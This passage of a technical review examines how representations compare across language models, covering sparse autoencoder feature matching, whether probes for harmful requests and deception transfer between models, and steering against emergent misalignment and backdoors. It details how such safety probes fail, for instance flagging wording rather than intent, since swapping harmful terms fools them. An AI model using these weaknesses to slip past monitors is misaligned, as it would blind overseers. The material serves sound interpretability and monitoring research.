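Word embeddings approximate the main directions of this table. Apart from a constant shared by all four seasons, the two strongest directions are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), each with strength 0.8. Using them as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), four points in order around a circle. More generally, Karkada and colleagues prove that if co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two items in a cycle, the coordinates are sines and cosines of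 position. For sequences with ends, such as years, the coordinates trace a rippled curve. The proofs apply to word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also closely matched the internal representations of large language models.

Suppose that two models learn this circle and a researcher regresses the co-occurrence table out of their similarity. No similarity remains, so the researcher reports that the models share no knowledge of the seasons beyond text statistics. That is true in a sense, but the text has those statistics because winter comes between autumn and spring.

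A structure that survives the removal of direct co-occurrences may still come from co-occurrence statistics. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months and retrained the word embeddings, and the months still formed a circle at moderate embedding sizes. Many other words vary in frequency with the time of year, as "snow" and "harvest" presumably do, and their co-occurrence counts with each month are enough to recover the order of the months.

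If the Platonic representation hypothesis is right, subtracting the word co-occurrence table removes the structure on which models converge. In Huh and colleagues' proof, the ideal inner products for words are the entries of that table plus a constant.

Not every statistic of the text can be defended this way, however. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied how models represent the numbers 0 to 999. In every model examined, the number embeddings vary periodically, with strong peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The same peaks appear in the raw frequencies of numbers in the training text, with no model involved, so they are not by themselves evidence of shared knowledge of arithmetic.

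To test whether the similarity reflected usable information, they trained probes to predict a number's last digit from its embedding and scored them on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect accuracy). They then retrained a transformer on altered versions of the same text.

| Model and training text | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | Last-digit probe |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original text | yes | 85 |
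| Transformer, numbers moved to unrelated passages | yes | 29 |
| Transformer, every number replaced at random, same frequencies | yes | chance |
| LSTM (an older architecture), original text | yes | chance |
| word2vec (static embeddings), original text | yes | 29 |

Word frequencies alone can produce the peaks, so agreement on them is very weak evidence of any further similarity. The last digit is readable only with co-occurrence between numbers and the surrounding text and among the numbers themselves. The transformer extracted far more from the same text than static embeddings did. If two transformers agree on last digits, a frequency baseline shouldn't remove that agreement, and a static-embedding baseline should remove only part of it.

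Other work also finds that simple statistics explain only part of what language models learn. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that corpus-wide averages predict much of how a word's average representation changes from layer to layer, and how a model develops early in training. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) tracks how models learn to connect words with descriptions of a scene. Co-occurrence counts explained the early progress of transformers, but later gains diverged from the counts. These results suggest another control. Researchers could subtract each word's average activation in each model, then compare how the two models adjust the word to its context.

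Co-occurrence structure is therefore not trivial in general, but it can be for a particular claim. Someone who claims that two models learned the same associations should adjust for length, format and word frequency, but not for co-occurrence. Someone who claims that both models represent who did what to whom should show that the similarity remains after also adjusting for the static-embedding table, because averaged word vectors ignore word order. For harm or deception, adjusting for word tables may remove the property along with its vocabulary, as it did in the four prompts. It is safer there to contrast texts that use the same words, and to use a text-only classifier as a reference for any probe.

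## Matching sparse autoencoder features across models

Similarity scores computed over inputs can't show whether two models share a particular feature. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to offer a more direct test, because they turn a layer's activations into a list of candidate features that researchers can compare individually. But the lists have no common order, so researchers must first match features between the models. They usually pair each feature with its best match and then score the pairs, but selecting the best matches inflates the score.

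### What an SAE feature is

An SAE is a small network that learns to reproduce the activations of one layer of a language model. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. In a TopK SAE, a common type, it keeps only the k largest, for example 64 of 16,384. Each entry of z is a feature. Its encoder direction (a row of W_enc) determines when it is active, and it adds its decoder direction (a column of W_dec), scaled by its activation, to the reconstruction. The two directions can differ considerably, and *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found a median cosine of only 0.5 between them.

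If two SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model, researchers can match features by the cosine similarity between their directions. Different models' dimensions don't correspond, so researchers match features across models by how strongly the features' activations correlate on the same tokens. This requires the models to tokenize text the same way.

A claim that features are universal can mean at least three things:

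- **Same features:** most features in one SAE have a close counterpart in the other.
- **Same subspace:** the two sets of features cover the same directions as a group, but divide them up differently.
- **Same relations:** matched features are arranged alike, so that "king" lies relative to "queen" in one model as it does in the other.

### The best of 32,768 random directions

Even random dictionaries produce matches. Take one direction in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2's smallest version, and compare it with 32,768 random directions. Each cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. As in the search for the best pair of layers, the highest of N such scores is well above the average, at about

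√(2 ln N / d) = √(2 × 10.4 / 768) = 0.16

This slightly overestimates the average, which is closer to 0.15. Chance matches improve slowly as the dictionary grows but much faster as the number of dimensions shrinks.

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* divides the average best cosine similarity between features of SAEs trained from different random seeds by its value for random dictionaries. In a small transformer with 128 dimensions, the average reached 0.73, or 2.44 times chance, which puts chance at 0.30. In Pythia-410M, the ratio was between 4.3 and 4.7. This doesn't show that Pythia's features are more reproducible, because the highest possible ratio is 3.3 in the small model, and that limit rises with width. In the small model, the SAEs' reconstruction error leveled off by epoch 20, while their features still matched no better than random ones. The match then kept improving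 for more than 1,000 epochs, so good reconstruction doesn't imply reproducible features.

The formula assumes that directions are spread evenly, but real features are not spread that way. If all 32,768 directions lay within the same 150 dimensions, the best match would average about 0.33 by chance. Features can also cluster. *Open Source Replication* describes a group of very rarely active features with almost the same encoder direction, which reappeared across random seeds. Matching by encoder direction would count every feature in that group as a separate match, although the SAEs share only one direction there.

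An empirical null is estimated from the actual dictionaries, so it includes this unevenness. For example, a researcher can replace one dictionary with random directions that have the same covariance as its real features, then repeat the matching. Real features that match better than the random directions have more in common than a shared subspace.

Matching by activations needs a different null because rare features can be active on the same tokens by chance. Suppose a feature is active on 3 of 30,000 tokens, and the other SAE has 10,000 unrelated features that are equally rare. Each has about a 9 in 30,000 chance of sharing a token with the first feature, so about three of them will. If activations are either on or off, sharing one token of three gives a correlation of about 0.33. To measure this effect, a researcher can shift one model's activations along the text by a fixed number of tokens,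 then repeat the matching, any filtering and the scoring.

### Relations among matched features

Lan and colleagues tested for similar relations in pairs of related language models, such as Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each pair of layers, they took four steps:

1. Run the same web text, usually 22,500 to 30,000 tokens, through both models and record the features' activations.
2. Pair each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
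3. Drop pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs that respond to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs that share a partner.
4. Put the remaining decoder directions into two tables, with matched features in the same row, and compute SVCCA and RSA.

The rows of these tables are features instead of inputs, so the scores measure how the features are arranged. Typically, about 20% of the pairs passed the filters. The scores in brackets in the table are averages over shuffled pairs.

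| Comparison | Pairs kept | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version | about 50% | 0.84 (0.008) | 0.25 (0.0004) |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 11, and Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 10–30% | 0.70 (0.009) | 0.195 (0.0004) |

RSA is far lower because it depends on the distances between features, which SVCCA largely ignores. The scores are therefore good evidence that the matched features correspond linearly, but they show only weak agreement between the models in which features are closest to each other.

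Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features that share a topic. In two Pythia models, 24 matched features for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. In two Gemma models, 21 features for countries scored 0.39 against 0.17, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07).

Their three controls rule out different explanations:

| Control | What it rules out | Matching and filtering repeated? |
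|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the surviving pairs | a score that any pairing of these features would get | no |
| Use random sets of features as large as a topic group | a score due only to the group's size | not specified |
| Compare SAEs from a randomized model with SAEs from the trained one | a score that any SAE fed the same text would get | yes |

Lan and colleagues matched features by their activations but scored them by their decoder directions, so a chance match doesn't automatically raise the score. Shuffling only the surviving pairs is therefore less of a problem than it would be if they had also used the matching correlations as the score.

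The filters are harder to defend because Lan and colleagues chose them partly because they raised the scores. In two SAEs from one small model, removing features that respond to periods and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing features that respond to seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the gain didn't come simply from having fewer pairs. But requiring a shared word favors features that track word forms. If both models place features for related words close together, they can score well even if they share only word associations. The token shift described above would test the whole procedure, and it would also be useful to know how many pairs survive it.

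The control with a randomized Pythia-70M gave very low scores and kept only 1% of the pairs. However, Lan and colleagues trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public SAEs in their main Pythia comparison. Even between trained models, SAEs trained this way kept only 2% to 4% of their pairs. Two such SAEs from the same trained model, with different seeds, had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 at matching layers. There was therefore little similarity for randomization to remove.

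It also isn't a full untrained-network baseline, because only one of the two models is randomized. Two randomized models could have similar features that neither shares with a trained model.

### Different features from the same model

Scores between models also need an upper reference point, which is how well two SAEs match when trained on the same model's activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

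By this definition, the SAEs shared 42% of 32,768 features in Pythia-160M and only 30% of 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B. Chance can't explain these percentages, since a cosine of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations above zero for random directions in 768 dimensions. The choice of threshold affects the result, but the cosines fell into two fairly distinct groups. According to an earlier post by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, a cutoff of 0.7 excludes over 99% of features whose encoder and decoder pairings disagree.

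Those excluded features still had an average cosine of 0.33, about twice the value for evenly spread random directions. They may be partly related or concentrated in fewer dimensions, so an empirical null would be useful.

Many unshared features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations. The most similar feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, was active on short strings inside longer, often foreign words. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of each one's features had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

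If an SAE finds a deception feature in one model but not in another, the second model may still represent deception in a way that its SAE happened not to isolate. Training several SAEs on each model would show how often this happens.

Matches can also be misleading if the SAEs start from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed, so features in SAEs of equal size may match partly because of their shared initialization. This could have raised Lan and colleagues' scores between Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version, but it is less likely to have affected their scores between the 2B and 9B models, whose widths differ.

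### Different features in the same subspace

A feature can fail to reappear because the new SAE misses that part of the activation space or because it divides that part differently. For example, if some activations vary only within a plane, one SAE can cover the plane with three directions 120° apart, and another can use the same three directions rotated by 60°. Both can reconstruct every point, but no feature in one SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any feature in the other. Goodfire, an interpretability company, makes the related point that a group of SAE features can capture a curved shape even though no single feature does.

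Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared features across 96 SAEs from one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they estimated the probability that another SAE contains a feature whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. This probability averaged about 0.75. About half the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

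These SAEs look much more reproducible than Paulo and Belrose's, but the studies aren't directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and they didn't require the encoder directions to match. Reproducibility also depends on the type of SAE. An older type, which penalizes feature activity instead of keeping a fixed number of features active, had almost no unstable features in GPT-2, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

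Removing the unstable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features did. The unstable features also tended to track spelling. Automatic explanations contained the word "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones.

Together, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable features. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also captured much of the variation in another SAE's unstable features. This overlap needs to be compared with a random baseline, because a random 400-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space captures 52% of the variation on average. Gerasimov and colleagues report such a baseline for synthetic data but not for GPT-2. The SAEs also take the same activations as input, which could make their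 main directions similar even if their features were not.

Gerasimov and colleagues got better evidence from a classifier, which they trained on one SAE to recognize unstable features from their decoder directions and then applied to another. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7 on both SAEs, compared with about 0.2 for labeling every feature unstable. Unstable features therefore occupy a recognizable region that reappears across seeds.

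The synthetic data show that this pattern can arise when SAEs divide up the same subspace differently. Of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself still matched across runs much better than chance. This doesn't prove that all unstable features in GPT-2 arise the same way.

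Gerasimov and colleagues also ran a version of the control missing from Lan and colleagues' study, training several SAEs on one randomly initialized GPT-2 and comparing them with each other. Few features were stable, although many still received convincing automatic explanations. The stability in the trained GPT-2 therefore depends on the network's training, not only on the SAEs and the input text.

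### When the SAE fails until the activations are rotated

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70M that EleutherAI had trained from different seeds. Each copy had its own SAE, and the SAEs' decoder directions matched closely across copies, with an average best-match cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers. But one copy's SAE failed to reconstruct another copy's activations. From the third block onward, the explained variance was negative, meaning the SAE did worse than always predicting the average activation.

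McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation from one copy's activations to the other's on a single batch of text. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. McCann concludes in *Features of SAEs are universal* that the models learn the same features up to a random rotation.

The rotations do look random in one respect. The squared distance between R and the identity matrix is 2d − 2 × trace(R), and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero. With d = 512, the expected distance is √1024, or 32, and McCann measured 31.99. So on average, an axis of one copy has no special relation to the same axis of another, as expected for models with independent random starting weights.

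This makes the close decoder match puzzling. If a random rotation separates the copies, directions for the same feature should be nearly perpendicular before alignment, and the best cosine among 4,096 candidates should be about 0.16. A likely explanation is that the SAEs shared their starting weights and hardly moved from them. McCann trained them on only about 65,000 tokens and reports no control for shared initialization. The decoder match may therefore reflect the shared starting weights rather than anything about the models. Giving each SAE its own seed would show whether this is the cause.

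Good reconstruction after rotation is also weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. In a small transformer that McCann trained to track brackets, the SAE explained 98% to 99% of the variance of rotated activations from other copies of the model, but it also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The noise contained no features beyond that covariance.

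A more direct test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation between a feature's activations in two copies rose from 0.01–0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. Rotation recovers some of the same features, but not a whole shared dictionary. McCann recommends reporting the decoder cosine and the explained variance before and after rotation, and this correlation should be reported with them.

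Neither the matching nor the measures used by Lan and colleagues depend on the models' axes, so McCann's criticism of decoder cosines does not apply to their work, although the post suggests it does.

### Which claim the evidence supports

| Study | Best-supported claim | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | same features, for 30–42% of a dictionary within one model | an empirical null for the weaker matches |
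| Gerasimov and colleagues | same features for many, and probably a shared subspace for unstable ones, within one model | random subspaces in GPT-2 |
| Lan and colleagues | same relations among a selected minority of features across models | a null that repeats matching and filtering |
| McCann | similar overall geometry after rotation, and some of the same features | SAEs with different starting weights |

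None of these results shows that two models share a complete set of features, and safety-relevant features may be among the harder ones to match. Gerasimov et al. and Paulo and Belrose both found that rarely active features were less likely to reappear, and deception is presumably rare in ordinary text. But most of the unstable features in GPT-2 tracked spelling, while broader concepts tended to be stable. A researcher interested in a safety-relevant feature should therefore measure how often it reappears within each model before trying to match it across models.

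## Do probes for harm or deception carry over between models?

A probe avoids the matching problem of sparse autoencoders because labeled examples define the property in advance. To test whether the probe carries over, a researcher can apply it to a second model and measure how well it separates the two classes. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

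If a probe trained on one model reaches an AUC of 0.9 on a second model, the result is hard to interpret without two baselines. One is a text-only classifier, which uses the prompt's words but no activations. If it also reaches 0.9, the probe may carry over only because both models' activations reflect the same alarming words. The other is a probe trained on the second model's activations with the same labels, whose score is the upper limit for the transferred probe.

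The gap to the ceiling is easy to underestimate because AUC compresses differences near 1. If each class's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the distance between the class averages, in standard deviations, is

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a separation of 1.81, and an AUC of 0.99 to 3.29. A transferred probe that scores 0.9 where the model's own probe scores 0.99 has therefore lost almost half of the separation.

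### Probes that detect wording

Researchers often report that probes separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this result in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with accuracies above 98%. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, scored 84% to 100% on the same data, mostly above 95%.

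They then had a language model replace the harmful terms in malicious prompts with harmless ones but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these new prompts as harmless. That share rose to between 83% and 100% when the language model rephrased the prompts, so the probes had relied heavily on sentence form. The probes also relied on single words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

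On new datasets, the probes failed in the opposite direction. A Llama 3.1 70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions, with ordinary instructions as the harmless class, detected 0.4% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench. This is probably because AdvBench consists of instructions, and a probe that has learned to separate questions from instructions will classify nearly all of them as harmless.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probing itself is inadequate, but nothing in their training data penalized the probes for relying on wording. The models can recognize harm, since they classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly when asked directly. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) provides evidence that the training data are the main problem. In five models, probes trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions had an AUC above 0.99 on similar data. On 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless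 requests about the same topic, the AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. With thresholds chosen on the original data, the probes flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests. Text-only classifiers also got worse on the matched pairs. But probes trained on matched pairs could distinguish harmful from harmless requests in all three models tested this way.

For other properties, the text-only baseline ranges from nearly sufficient to useless:

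- **Sycophancy:** In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-based classifier reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.97 on responses from a Gemma model, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. For a Llama model, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08.
- **Deceptive commitment:** *The Point of No Return* (2026) tried to predict where in its written reasoning a model commits to deceiving. Word-based classifiers stayed near chance, while activations carried a useful signal.
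- **Need for tools:** Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, wrote 220 queries with misleading wording, such as a question that mentions "Current Stock" but already contains the number it asks for. Probes for what a query requires beat the best text-only baseline by 20 to 24 percentage points.

The last result is especially convincing because one of the baselines used sentence embeddings from a separate language model, which capture much more than word counts. A probe could beat a word-count baseline just because the model's representations encode which words are related.

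### From a base model to its successors

Probes transfer most easily between a model and its own descendants, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so both models use the same coordinates. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied each one, unchanged, to two successors: the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the reasoning model by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model.

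Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, which use the same alarming words in both classes. He grouped each type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart and always tested on a group the probe had not seen. He also measured the angle between the two models' safety directions, each running from the model's average activation for safe prompts to its average for unsafe ones.

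| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: transferred, own probe | Angle | Chat: transferred, own probe | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875, 0.881 | 35° | 0.872, 0.899 | 34° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897, 0.930 | 35° | 0.925, 0.948 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903, 0.923 | 31° | 0.926, 0.951 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942, 0.958 | 31° | 0.938, 0.948 | 17° |

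The safety direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The transferred probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 below the successor's own probe. The classes were slightly easier to separate in the successors than in the base models, so comparing only with the base can hide a loss. For one distilled model, the interval includes a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos notes that the intervals are too narrow because the training sets overlap.

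To check whether 35° is unusual, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. Distillation rotated these by similar amounts. In three of the four families, the safety direction rotated slightly more than the 35 controls based on arbitrary splits of the prompt groups, and in the fourth it rotated slightly less. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to rotate directions in general, not the safety direction in particular.

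The best text-only classifier, which used short character sequences, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, 0.15 to 0.20 below the base models' probes. This margin may overstate how much information about harm the probes capture. The classifier was trained on about 400 prompts and tested on groups it had never seen, so it had no information about alarming words missing from its training data, whereas a language model has already learned that "stab" resembles "shoot". Averaged static word embeddings would be a fairer baseline because they also encode such similarities.

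The probes' margin over the text-only classifier was less consistent on an independent set of prompts from OR-Bench, which contrasts toxic requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. The classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, a margin of 0.03 to 0.20. The probes still transferred between models, with changes in AUC between −0.015 and +0.053. But at their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions. These probes evidently respond in part to whether a prompt sounds harmful, and that response also carried over between models.

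The threshold carried over less well than the ranking. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts. AUC may not change when this happens, because adding a constant to every score pushes more prompts over the threshold without changing their ranking. The threshold also failed to carry over between datasets. One that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. An auditor who reuses a probe therefore has to choose a new threshold for the new model and the prompts it will receive.

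### Why the angle predicts transfer poorly

A linear probe's score is w · x + b, where x is the activation, w is the probe's weight vector and b is a constant. Moving an activation at right angles to w doesn't change the score. The angle between two safety directions, however, depends on their components in every dimension.

Suppose the average activations for safe and unsafe prompts differ by (2, 0) in the base model, and the prompts in each class vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe that uses only the first coordinate has an AUC of 0.92. In the successor, the spread is the same but the averages differ by (2, 1.4), so the safety direction has rotated by 35°. The transferred probe's AUC is still 0.92 because the averages still differ by 2 along the first coordinate. The best achievable AUC rises to 0.96, because a new probe could also use the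 second coordinate.

In this example, the transferred probe keeps 82% of the separation available in the successor, which is the cosine of 35°. Tsatsos derives the same cosine rule for any two round, equally spread classes if rotation is the only cause of the loss. The rule predicts that probes will keep 82% to 86% of the separation in the distilled models. They kept 88% to 98%, possibly because part of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from four models (p = 0.035) and the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

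Even the predicted loss in AUC is small. The distilled Llama model's own probe scores 0.930. With a rotation of 35°, the transferred probe's predicted AUC is about 0.89, and it scored 0.897.

A small angle can also greatly reduce a probe's performance if the activations within each class vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the class means again differ by 2 along the probe's direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, but the standard deviation along the second coordinate is 20, perhaps because the prompts differ in length. If the successor rotates all its activations by only 10°, some of that variation enters the probe's score, and the AUC falls from 0.92 to about 0.65. Without information about how the activations vary, the angle therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the damage.

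Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a more general version of the argument. They divide a representation into the part that a set of probes can read and the part that none of them can. If the probes for two models produce the same scores on every input, the readable parts are the same up to an invertible linear map, however much the rest differs. Transfer therefore requires only that the readable parts match in this way. They used this idea to move safety monitors from a Qwen model to a Mistral model without labels from the Mistral model.

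### Between unrelated model families

Models from different families don't share coordinates, so applying one model's probe to another requires a transfer map. Researchers usually run ordinary text through both models and fit a linear function that predicts the first model's activations from the second's. The first model's probe can then score the predicted activations. Fitting the map doesn't require labels for harm or deception.

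Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this in all six directions between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts and tested probes for whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. To compare each transferred probe with the target model's own probe, they calculated

share kept = (AUC of transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUC of own probe − 0.5)

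The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the models' own probes. The models' own probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, so the transferred probes scored roughly 0.88 to 0.93. They kept only 65% to 79% of the separation d′, so they lost some information but still clearly worked.

This is good evidence that some probes can cross between families, though none of these probes tested for harm or deception. A sentiment probe could also carry over through shared vocabulary alone, because reviews use words such as "terrible" and "delicious". Truthfulness is the harder test, but a model's representation of a false answer isn't the same as its representation of an intention to deceive.

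A smaller experiment from 2026 had much less success. One person with about four weeks' experience in the field ran it on models with only 1 to 3 billion parameters. On 10,000 texts, the best debiased CKA between models from different families was about 0.2, compared with 0.91 between two Llama models. None of 500 shuffles reached the observed scores, so the p-value was about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles allow.

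A toxicity probe transferred from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen2.5 1.5B was only 64% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe for sports news reached 71%, and one for sentiment stayed near chance. The task may explain some of the weakness, since the toxicity probe reached only 74% even between the two Llama models. The map between models may also contribute. Fitting it to texts from the task itself lowered accuracy on sports news to 50%, which suggests overfitting.

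The experiment covers only one pair of families, so it doesn't show that transfer between families fails in general. Sadeghi and Becker used larger models, a different layer depth and different tests, any of which could explain their better results. Measuring accuracy instead of AUC explains only part of the gap. With normally distributed scores and a well-chosen threshold, 64% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69, still far below 0.88.

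### "Rift" and the missing text-only baseline

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) makes the boldest claim about deception, reporting that a probe trained on one model family works in two others. Nyoma ran the same 48 neutral prompts through every model and described each new activation by its cosine similarity to that model's 48 reference activations, rather than fitting a map between models. Each activation becomes a list of 48 numbers, and each position in the list corresponds to the same prompt in every model, so a probe trained on one model's lists can score another's. Nyoma also standardized the numbers within each model.

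The test used honest and false answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B gave about 24 facts. Nyoma produced the lies by telling each model that it was playing a fiction game in which the right answer was wrong. The average AUC between model families was 0.933, and all six results were significant in permutation tests. That significance means little because every lie came with the role-play instructions and every honest answer with a short, direct question, so a text-only classifier that looked for the word "game" could separate them perfectly.

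Nyoma recognized the problem and added two controls:

| Control | Result | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Train on role-play lies and test on a bluffing game in another family, and the reverse | average AUC of 0.821 | both formats tell the model to give a false answer |
| Pad the honest prompts to the length of the lying prompts | 0.87–0.90 between Qwen and SmolLM2; pairs with Phi-3 collapse or reverse | length or the padding itself could explain the failure |

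Because the format changes, the probe can't be recognizing only one fixed template, but it could still be detecting an instruction to say something untrue. A classifier trained on sentence embeddings of one kind of prompt might also transfer to the other, but Nyoma reports no text-only classifier.

In the length test, the AUC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The probe ranked almost every honest answer above the lies, so the padding reversed the signal. If the padding had only removed the signal, the AUC would have been about 0.5. Nyoma found that padding affected Phi-3's activations unusually strongly but leaves this case unresolved. For at least one of the three families, then, what the probe detects depends heavily on the prompt's form.

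A better test would keep the instructions fixed and vary whether the model lies. In the bluffing game, the models chose whether to lie, so a researcher could compare facts that a model knew but lied about with facts that it knew and reported truthfully. A text-only classifier could then use only the facts to tell the two groups apart. If a probe trained on this contrast in Qwen also worked in SmolLM2, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared representation of deception.

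### When similarity and transfer disagree

Probes can transfer between models even when the models' representations have low similarity. Sadeghi and Becker's fitted maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variance in activations on the test texts, yet every transferred probe kept at least 81% of its advantage over chance. CKA can be close to zero in such a case. Suppose two models share one feature of variance 0.5, and each also has 50 directions of variance 1 that are unrelated to the other model. Their CKA is about 0.005 with unlimited inputs, but a map fitted on enough text would transfer a probe for that feature perfectly, so an auditor who relied on CKA would discard a working monitor.

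A probe can also transfer too poorly to be useful even when two models are significantly similar. In the small experiment with Gemma and Qwen, the permutation test showed that the models had something in common across 10,000 texts, but the toxicity probe was wrong on more than a third of its cases. Similarly, Usama and Chang's correctness probe beat the majority guess by only about three points. Relying on the similarity score in such cases is the more dangerous mistake, because the auditor would deploy a monitor that misses much of what it should catch.

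A researcher can avoid both mistakes by testing the probe on labeled examples from the new model. This is easy for harmful requests because the labels describe the prompts and stay valid for any model. The researcher could also train a new probe on the same prompts with little extra work, so transfer saves relatively little. Labels for deception depend on what each model knows and says, so the researcher has to collect them again for every model. Transfer would save more work for deception, but the evidence that deception probes transfer is much weaker.

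## Do steering directions carry over between models?

When a probe works in a second model, it shows that the model's activations contain the property, but not that the model uses it. Steering is a causal test of whether it does. Researchers apply a transfer map to the source model's steering direction. As with probes, the map is fitted on texts that both models process. They then add the mapped direction to the target model's activations and measure whether the model's behavior changes.

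The early evidence conflicts. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) report successful transfer in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer's team carried over directions for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviors set off by a trigger) in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Syed (2026) also changed behavior with mapped directions in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, but random directions often changed it about as much.

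### When random directions work too

Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. This kind of training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts behaving badly on requests unrelated to code. Syed measured one symptom by counting how many answers to 115 prompts contained code or referred to insecure programming. Only 15 of the prompts were about coding. Fine-tuning raised the count from 4 to between 43 and 76.

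For each model, the misalignment direction was the average last-layer activation after fine-tuning minus the average before it. Subtracting this direction from the fine-tuned model's activations lowered the count by 21 to 51. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length changed it by at most 2. In the fourth, Gemma, the result depended on the random seed.

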